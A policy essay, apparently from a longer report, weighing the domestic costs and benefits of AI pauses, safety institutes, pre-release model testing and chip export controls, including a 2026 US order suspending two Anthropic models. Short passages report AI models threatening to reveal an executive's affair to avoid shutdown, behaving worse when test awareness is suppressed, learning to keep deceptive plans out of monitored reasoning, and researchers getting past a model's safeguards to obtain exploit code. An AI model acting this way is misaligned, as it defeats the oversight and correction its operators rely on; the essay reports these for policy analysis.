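The case for an American pause is stronger than the phrase "letting China win" suggests. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so a pause would slow them too. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet keep a foreign government from stealing their models. If these companies race, China might get the most powerful systems almost as soon as they are built. A pause would give the companies time to improve their security. In Gan's example, halving diffusion extends the longest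 safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and lowers the risk after it from 29 to 18 percent. Limiting a rival's chips can also lengthen a lead.

However, the pause removes far less risk if the rival's programme stays dangerous after the American one is finished. At the high risks in Gan's example, even the resulting 5-point cut outweighs a year's delay, unless AI would have added far more than 1 point to growth. At lower risks, the cut may be too small to justify the delay. With a 1 percent risk from racing and the rest of the model unchanged, a 12-month pause would remove about 0.8 points of risk if the danger ended when the first programme finished, just above the 0.7-point threshold for justifying the delay. If the danger continued, the pause would remove about 0.4 points, which is below the threshold.

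A partial slowdown by one participant may also achieve little. In Gan's model of competing companies, cutting the share of compute for capability research from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish only from month 18 to about month 22, because the supply of chips keeps growing. If one company adopts the slower pace that would suit all of them, its competitors slow down only part of the way to that pace.

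### States that stopped first

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision helped bring about a 1972 treaty banning the weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

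The decision failed to restrain the Soviet Union, and the treaty had no inspections that might have exposed the cheating. But it still arguably passed the domestic benefit test. American nuclear weapons already deterred a major attack, so biological weapons added little, and developing them further might have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power would give up much more by slowing down alone than the United States did by giving up weapons it barely needed.

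The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 went better. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service without negotiating a treaty. The weapons had lost most of their military purpose with the end of the Cold War, and both governments had the same worry about Soviet warheads that led to the Nunn–Lugar programme. But neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises.

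Pauses in nuclear testing had mixed results. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared during the pause. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks later. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests alone in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, so he ended the pause after about a year and a half. He stopped tests again in October 1991, and the United States followed within a year. In 1996 Russia and the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and had little to learn from more.

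Nuclear tests shake the ground, so other countries can usually detect them. An AI company can train a model inside an ordinary data centre, and a rival may learn about it only when the model is finished. The Soviet Union's preparations for its 1961 nuclear tests are therefore a closer parallel to a secret AI advance than the tests themselves.

A rival may not believe the pause is sincere. After American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese experts told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the aim was to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince others that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise has to remain believable after AI has made the country much stronger and after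 new leaders with different aims have taken office. Public promises alone may not be enough, since a country could gain far more by breaking them than it would lose in reputation.

A promise to pause is easier to keep than that one because it covers a shorter time and the country gains less power while it lasts. The government could make the promise more believable by placing outside auditors in its AI companies and announcing when development would resume. But Finke points out that when an AI agreement has a fixed end date, developers can spend the wait preparing to resume at full speed. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement. A state that pauses alone doesn't owe its rival any notice, but this gives the rival less reason to stop too.

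## Safety research and evaluations: how much of the return stays at home

A state can fund safety research or model testing without slowing its own AI companies, which is the largest drawback of a pause. It also keeps some of the benefit for itself. Published research reaches every government at once, but a government that tests a model before release learns of the dangers early and can later turn to the people who ran the tests for advice.

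### Why keeping part of the benefit reduces free-riding

The American purchase of Russian uranium had joint products, since it gave Americans electricity and lowered the risk of nuclear theft for everyone. A testing laboratory is similar. Suppose either of two states can build one for 10. The state that builds it gets a benefit worth 12. Part of that benefit is private, and the other state also gets the rest. A second laboratory would give its owner the private part but add nothing to the shared part.

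A state that builds gains 2 whatever the other does, while one that waits gets the shared part free if the other builds and nothing otherwise.

| Benefit the builder keeps | Benefit both states get | Net gain from building | Gain from waiting if the other builds | Waiting is better if the chance that the other builds is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
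| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Never |

The laboratory passes the domestic benefit test by the same margin in every row, but a state has less temptation to wait as the builder keeps more of the benefit. In the last row, the private benefit alone covers the cost, so each state builds its own laboratory whatever the other does. But a state without a laboratory now gets 1 instead of 12.

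### What the payer keeps

| What the state pays for | What it keeps | What everyone gets |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Early warning, and time to protect its own networks | Published results, and repairs to software that other countries also use |
| Testing foreign models | Knowledge of what rivals can do | Published comparisons |
| Testing models for military use | Fewer failures in its own armed forces | Little, unless it publishes the methods |
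| Research grants | Trained experts and a first look at the findings | The published methods |
| Work on technical standards | Rules that suit its own companies | A common way to measure risk |

Expert staff may be the most underrated domestic benefit. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. If a British company and a foreign one disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the government can ask people who have tested both companies' models. However, staff can leave for better-paid jobs, and some will go abroad.

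The standards row is different because part of the gain comes at other countries' expense. A common test that happens to suit American products may win American firms customers from European ones. This counts as a benefit to the United States, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

### What governments spend

The main American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The institute gives its own budget as £66 million a year (roughly $88 million), excluding an extra £120 million from October 2026.

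NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks Congress to raise the American centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. (*NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million.) The increase would pay for 34 new posts and double the reports published on advanced models in 2027, from four to eight. It is the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by dropping one-off projects that Congress had chosen.

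The centre has political support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. A House committee then advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But by November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News found. If it doesn't resume publishing, other countries will lose most of what the centre used to give them, and so will American hospitals and companies that relied on its public reports.

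Britain spends more on research that it intends to share. Its Alignment Project funds work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The project began with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Researchers can get up to £1 million each, as well as computing power and help from the institute's staff. Because many of them work abroad, other countries gain some of the expertise as well as the findings.

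Figures for other countries are less complete. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. The institute has also contributed to the Alignment Project. Singapore placed its institute in a research centre that had started in 2022 with S$50 million for a broader programme on trust in digital technology. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them enforce the EU's AI law. Japan's institute is part of a government technology agency. China's equivalent, founded in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research bodies, so it has no single budget.

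The next table shows how much each budget would have to achieve in a year to be worth its cost to the country that pays. The third column uses Shulman and Thornley's method, with lives valued at $3 million in Britain and $7 million elsewhere. The last column is based only on an AI incident short of catastrophe that would cost the country $1 billion.

| Public body | Yearly cost | Break-even fall in the risk of a global catastrophe | Or break-even fall in the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident |
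|---|---|---|---|
| American centre, current budget | $11 million | 1 in 59 million | 1.1 points |
| American centre, requested budget | $27 million | 1 in 24 million | 2.7 points |
| AI Security Institute | $88 million | 1 in 660,000 | 8.8 points |
| Canadian institute | $7 million | 1 in 11 million | 0.7 points |

The figures in the third column are small only because the budgets are small. Each dollar has to remove as much risk as before, so the American centre still fails the test on Jones's baseline.

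I find the last column more persuasive. If a test revealed a weakness in time to prevent one $1 billion attack, the avoided loss would cover the cost of the enlarged American centre for 37 years. That seems possible for a body that studies how well AI models can hack. But NIST's performance measure counts published reports, not avoided losses, so Congress can't use it to tell whether the centre has ever prevented losses close to that amount.

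### The reasons that governments give

Official documents mostly emphasize the benefits that stay at home. NIST asks for the extra money to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The work includes studying Chinese models and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress supported the funding, similarly calls such work critical to maintaining the country's edge.

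British ministers talk less about dominance and more about jobs. When the Alignment Project began, the UK government linked it to public services and high-skilled work, and said Britain was in a unique position to lead. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted research to ensure that AI was "behaving in our interests". In the same article, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, defended the grants by the harm they might prevent worldwide rather than by their benefit to Britain, warning that systems beyond human control could have "profound global implications".

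Neither government's documents include an estimate of the size of the domestic benefits. The claim about jobs is also weaker than it sounds, because a researcher who takes an alignment grant would probably have had another skilled job otherwise.

### Seeing a model before its release

Early access to a new model is valuable to a government because officials can look for dangers before criminals can use the model. Other countries cannot easily share that access. The United States tried to make it routine with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

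Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies design secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government and the developer jointly choose these partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a May draft would have allowed 90 days.

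An extra thirty days before release could matter a good deal. If open models catch up with the hacking abilities of closed ones in four to seven months, the extra month gives defenders 14 to 25 percent more time before anyone can download an equally capable model. Defenders also get that month before attackers can try to get around the closed model's safeguards.

The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws. The benefit stays in the United States if the clearinghouse repairs a hospital's own network, but if it repairs a program used worldwide, foreigners who install the update are safer too.

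The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The models returned on July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI and the more left-wing Center for American Progress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026) seldom agree on regulation, but both concluded that the arrangement was not really voluntary.

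The limited release of GPT-5.6 is an extreme case in which nearly all of the defensive benefit stayed at home, because American companies got the model early while foreign ones had to wait. Only a government with leading AI developers in its territory can insist on such a release. Britain has to persuade foreign companies to show it their models, and it offers them expert testing in return.

Outsiders know little about how the American arrangement works now. The administration finished a detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. A nonprofit sued for the documents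 and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House then refused to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide what it can do, but this doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Hospitals get no warning if the threshold is too high, and useful products arrive late if it is too low. Liu proposes that research centres already doing secret work for the military check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing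 trusted partners. The checks would add time and cost, but the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

A state can also keep most of the benefit of preparing for AI failures, wherever they start. Jackson, the RAND researcher who expects AI accidents to become normal, argues that this resilience is a source of national strength. He describes competition in AI as five races and thinks resilience helps in all of them. Countries compete to develop the most advanced systems, adopt AI across their economies, dominate the world market and gain military power, and they also have to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

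He starts from a distinction that Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied nuclear assistance, draws between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to make use of it. The winner of the sprint receives the benefits over many years, and accidents reduce them each year.

As an invented example, suppose one country starts using advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 100 a year from it, but the first loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, while the second loses only 15. The second country starts 120 behind, then gains 25 more than the first each year, so it catches up after 4.8 years. If it lost 35 a year instead of 15, catching up would take 24 years.

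There may be room for cheap improvements. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had a mature way of governing AI agents, although many were already using them. He wants companies, local governments and individuals to act, as well as national agencies, and compares this to civil defence and to preparations for terrorism after 2001.

Unlike most other safety measures, resilience works even if the careless developer is abroad. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a foreign AI agent as well as from a mistake by its own agent. The state doesn't need to know which developer is the weakest link or have any influence over it.

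Jackson's argument is weaker if winning the short-term race settles everything. A country with a decisive military lead might stop others from competing over the longer term, and no amount of resilience would then make up for a two-year delay. Backups also don't protect anyone from a system powerful enough to defeat the people trying to recover. The argument is about the many futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and it seems right to me for those.

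### When an army's own AI is the danger

Defence ministries have a selfish reason to care about alignment, since a system that pursues the wrong aim may harm its own side first. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes two failures of the American Patriot missile system. In 1991 a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

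Engineers can trace how conventional software reaches a decision, but they can't do this reliably with modern AI, which learns its behaviour from data. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had passed every earlier test because going for the coin and running to the right had led to the same result.

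According to CNAS, misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability. A more capable system gets better at pursuing the wrong aim, so an upgrade can increase the damage. It can also keep pursuing that aim where a merely clumsy system would correct itself. War makes such failures more likely because it creates situations nobody tested and because the enemy is trying to cause failures. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while soldiers may need a system that deceives the enemy but never its own commanders.

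The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy took a different view, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS argues that trust will soon limit what armies can do with AI, though it doesn't reject speed. A system that plans operations is most useful if it can connect to command networks, but commanders will be reluctant to connect a system they can't rely on. On this view, alignment research adds to military power, and a defence ministry could pay for it without caring about the rest of the world.

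Much of the evidence comes from artificial experiments, such as one in which models threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. CNAS acknowledges that researchers have seen more severe misbehaviour in such tests than in ordinary use. But tests may also understate misbehaviour. In some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be being tested, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

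An army also needs its own experts to buy AI well. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, where monitors can sometimes catch a plan to deceive. A buyer without that expertise might reject every model whose reasoning reveals such a plan. Developers would then have an incentive to train models to keep these plans out of their written reasoning, and the army would end up with a system just as dangerous but harder to monitor. This expertise stays mostly with the state that pays for it.

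### Would the companies pay anyway?

If unreliable models are hard to sell, AI companies should be willing to fund alignment work themselves, and the more they would fund, the less public money achieves. If companies would have done half of the work that the American centre's enlarged budget pays for, the other half would have to produce the whole benefit. The fall in catastrophe risk needed to break even would then double from 1 in 24 million to 1 in 12 million.

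CNAS accepts that companies have a commercial motive to invest in safety but, like Trout, doubts that it is strong enough while they compete for market share. Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a company is doing enough, so it gains little credit for doing more.

Companies' actions support both sides. OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project, which Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published a test of chemical risks called DualChem through a partnership with the American centre. So companies will pay for some shared work, at least when a public body organises it. But according to ABC News, OpenAI has also urged American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, presumably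 because public testing offers something it can't produce by itself.

Government funding probably adds independence to the safety work companies already do. Customers have reason to doubt a company's favourable report on its own model, and a company won't normally let a competitor examine an unreleased one. A government can test models from competing companies, and can use secret intelligence about how attackers work. Public money therefore adds most when it pays for independent tests, early warning and research too far from any product for companies to fund, and least when it pays for ordinary reliability, which customers already demand.

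### What security spending leaves out

A government that counts only domestic benefits will tend to favour projects whose benefits it can keep. Suppose one of ten similar states can afford a single project costing 10.

| Project | Benefit the payer keeps | Benefit to each of the ten states | Payer's net gain | Total benefit to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests of hacking ability | 11 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
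| Published alignment research | 2 | 9 | 1 | 92 |

The state should choose the secret tests, although the research would be worth more than four times as much to the ten states together. Both projects pass the domestic benefit test, so it should fund both if it can find another 10. The state would drop the research first when money is short, or when it thinks someone else may pay for it.

American policy leans in this direction. The secret tests in the June order cover only cyber capabilities. NIST's request also mentions chemical and biological threats, but its description of the new work doesn't mention loss of control. A test of hacking ability still gives some warning of that danger, because a model that can hack well is better able to copy itself to computers its operators don't control. The test doesn't show, however, whether the model would try to do so.

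Moving the centre's staff closer to the White House could strengthen this tendency. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would go there. Some critics told ABC News that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre might promptly warn the president about an attack on American networks but still publish nothing that helps a foreign developer avoid an accident.

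A government can make shared research more attractive by keeping slightly more of the benefit. Britain could ask grant holders to brief its security agencies before they publish, or to train British students. In the table, raising the research's kept benefit from 2 to 4 would put the research ahead of the secret tests without taking anything from the other nine states.

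## Compute controls: who pays, who gains and what escapes

Governments usually spend millions of dollars from public budgets on research grants and model tests. Compute controls use little public money but can cost companies billions in sales. Who pays and who benefits depends on whether the state restricts foreign buyers or its own companies.

An export control limits who abroad may buy or use a country's AI chips. A domestic limit restricts computing at home, for example by capping the size of a training run. The table gives an invented example of each, from the perspectives of the state that imposes it and its rival.

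| | Export control | Domestic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Home companies' losses | −6 | −6 |
| Greater safety for people at home | +3 | +8 |
| Home state's advantage over its rival | +5 | −5 |
| **Net result at home** | **+2** | **−3** |
| Net result for the rival | −5 | +13 |

The export control passes the domestic benefit test even though the two states together lose 3. The domestic limit would gain them 10 together, but it fails the test because the rival gets the same safety benefit and a better chance of overtaking. A rival short of chips is slower to exploit a domestic limit, so if the export control cut the lost advantage from 5 to 1, the domestic limit would pass too.

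### The American rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide system of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes got almost no access, and all other countries faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

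Two newer rules matter most in late 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials decide case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Officials normally refused these sales before, and they still normally refuse sales of anything stronger. An American laboratory must test the chips first, and the exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received.

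The second rule, in force since 19 November, covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's speed, or about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

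The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies' facilities in those countries are mostly exempt.

### What the controls cost Americans

Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about double that of a year earlier. It expects around $130 billion next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

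In the year to January 2025, China provided about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If that share had held, Nvidia would be selling China roughly $19 billion of products a quarter on top of the $130 billion. Those sales would come to $78 billion a year, so at a gross margin of 75 percent, the lost gross profit would be about $58 billion.

The true loss is probably much smaller. AI chips are scarce, so another customer may buy what a Chinese company can't. If other customers bought nine-tenths of the chips at the same price, the loss would be about $6 billion. Foreign shareholders would bear some of that, and their share doesn't count in the domestic benefit test. American AI companies would gain because they would face less competition for chips. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so Nvidia might have lost many of these sales anyway.

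By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, compute controls that cause a loss of $58 billion break even if they lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 11,000. If the loss is $6 billion, they break even at about 1 in 110,000. These thresholds leave out any military or commercial advantage, which could justify the controls even if they prevented no catastrophe.

Compute controls probably aren't forcing Nvidia to cut research at present, though a common objection to them is that lost sales leave American chipmakers with less money for research. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter and expects total operating expenses of about $11 billion in the next one. A smaller chipmaker with less cash might have to cut research, and Nvidia might too if the current boom ended.

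Administering the controls seems to cost little by comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. That estimate excludes the work of tracing chips through foreign intermediaries. The rule loosened the controls, but the Bureau justifies it as necessary to maintain American technological superiority. The Bureau doesn't put a value on that benefit or estimate how much computing power China would gain.

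### What escapes

China still has computing power, even though Nvidia forecasts no data-centre sales there. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. Chinese companies can also get around the controls in several ways, as in this invented example.

| Source of computing power | Rival's total |
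|---|---|
| No controls | 100 |
| Controls that nobody evades | 30 |
| Adding 10 from smuggled chips | 40 |
| Adding 15 rented abroad | 55 |
| Adding 10 from extra production at home | 65 |

In practice the controls remove 35 units, half the 70 they remove on paper. If their cost is unchanged, each unit they deny the rival costs twice as much as it first appeared.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. Enforcement has also become a political issue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats want records about an investigation in Singapore that involved Nvidia chips, and are examining whether American officials mishandled it.

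A Chinese company can get computing power without smuggling chips by renting it from a data centre in a third country that bought its chips legally. The November rule is meant to stop such rentals from getting around the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the example, the rule would reduce the rival's total from 65 to 50 if it worked perfectly.

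Of these, home production, such as Huawei's AI chips, harms the United States most in the long run. When someone smuggles or rents out an American chip, the country loses security, but the chipmaker still gets paid. When a Chinese company buys from Huawei instead, the United States also loses the sale, and Huawei gains money and experience. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's effort to produce nearly every major part of the chip supply chain itself. Chinese AI companies are also learning to get more out of limited computing power.

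Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CNAS describes how some Chinese developers do this with American models on a large scale, sometimes using fraudulent accounts. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, but distillation requires only the answers. It has also made Chinese progress harder to interpret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the reported training cost was only about $6 million. A developer that distills a model someone else paid to build can report a low cost without having found a much cheaper way to build one from scratch.

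Chip controls still hold a rival back when it uses distillation. Suppose distillation lets the rival do the same work with 30 percent less computing power. Its 65 units are then worth about 93, nearly as much as the original 100. But the rival could also have used distillation without the controls, and its 100 units would have been worth about 143. The controls therefore leave it with 35 percent less than it would otherwise have.

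### What a delay is worth

Even a control that nobody evades may not keep a capability from spreading. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) provides a framework in which each actor compares the cost of acquiring a capability with what it is worth to them. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips improve, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors decide to acquire it.

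Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today and the cost halves every eight months, the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give for the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose also that a control quadruples the cost.

| Actor | What the capability is worth to it | Can afford it without the control | Can afford it with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | $500 million | After 8 months | After 24 months |
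| Smaller state | $125 million | After 24 months | After 40 months |
| Criminal group | $16 million | After 48 months | After 64 months |

The control delays everyone by 16 months, however much they value the capability. In general, if the cost halves every *h* months and the control multiplies it by *m*, the delay is

*h* × log₂(*m*).

Doubling the cost adds a delay of 8 months, and multiplying it by ten adds about 27. If cheaper chips made the cost halve every four months instead of every eight, each delay would be half as long.

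The formula assumes that the control stays equally effective, but Sytsma expects enforcement to get harder as more actors can afford the capability. Officials can watch three actors, but watching three hundred may cost more than the government is willing to pay. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

To put a value on the delay, suppose the capability will cause a single wave of cyberattacks when it reaches criminals, costing the country $100 billion. If the damage comes *D* years later and defences remove a share *q* of it, the gain is

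100 × [1 − (1 − *q*) / 1.07ᴰ],

in billions of dollars, at a discount rate of 7 percent. A 16-month delay with no new defences is worth only $8.6 billion, because the same damage still arrives. If hospitals and banks use the time to repair enough software to halve the damage, the gain rises to $54 billion.

Based on rough figures for Nvidia, 16 months of controls would cost between $8 billion and $77 billion. The benefit of the delay alone barely covers the lowest estimate. Adding the benefit of the repairs covers a good part of the range, but the repairs cost money too. They also count as a benefit of the controls only if hospitals and banks couldn't have finished them in time otherwise.

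Sytsma reaches the same practical conclusion, that governments should use the time to build defences. They can also control the other resources needed to turn a capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the model has spread. For example, a government worried about biological weapons could restrict dangerous laboratory materials.

A single open release can end the delay for everyone. If the large state in the table publishes its model after 24 months, the criminal group doesn't have to wait until month 64. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that some users still lack the computing power or expertise to make full use of an open model.

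Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The most advanced model keeps getting more expensive to build, even as it gets cheaper to match the previous year's model. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to preventing misuse. A shortage of chips could keep China behind the United States for many years without long delaying its access to any particular hacking ability.

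### Why few states can act alone

If a chip supplier refuses to sell, the result depends on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. Let *G* be the security gain if the buyer gets no chips at all, *f* the fraction it can replace from other sources, and *π* the supplier's lost profit. The refusal is worthwhile when

(1 − *f*) × *G* > *π*.

If *G* is 20 and *π* is 6, the supplier should refuse to sell when the buyer can replace less than 70 percent of the chips. If five other countries sell similar chips, a country that refuses would lose its profit and change almost nothing.

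The United States can act alone because American companies design the leading AI chips and US rules apply to some products that foreign factories make with American technology. An identical British law would have little effect unless the United States joined.

A state that uses this power tends to weaken it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, an ally, built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s failed faster, because anyone could copy the software.

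AI chips are much harder to copy than software, so the navigation precedent fits them better. But each year that Chinese companies can't rely on American chips gives them more reason to buy Huawei's. This raises the fraction *f*, so a refusal that was worthwhile in 2022 may not be in 2030.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the United States used export law to restrict two finished AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. The export control therefore cut off American customers too.

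The two models were the same underneath, but Fable had stronger safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of them and got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the order on the company's response to these concerns. Another reason may have been officials' fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* attributes to a report based on a single source.

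According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order didn't make this technique harder for a foreign attacker to obtain, and in Sytsma's terms the delay was zero. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it. The government hasn't published its letter. If China-linked hackers did have access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, a sudden shutdown would be easier to defend.

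The government exempted some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised government testers more access before future releases. Both benefit Americans, but officials might have got them by asking, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at their request.

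The order also made American AI look less dependable. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for steadier suppliers, and that China's cheap open models are an obvious alternative. Customers who switch to an open Chinese model are no longer covered by any American safeguards.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported a Pentagon official's view that export controls can also restrain the AI companies themselves.

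### Safety or advantage?

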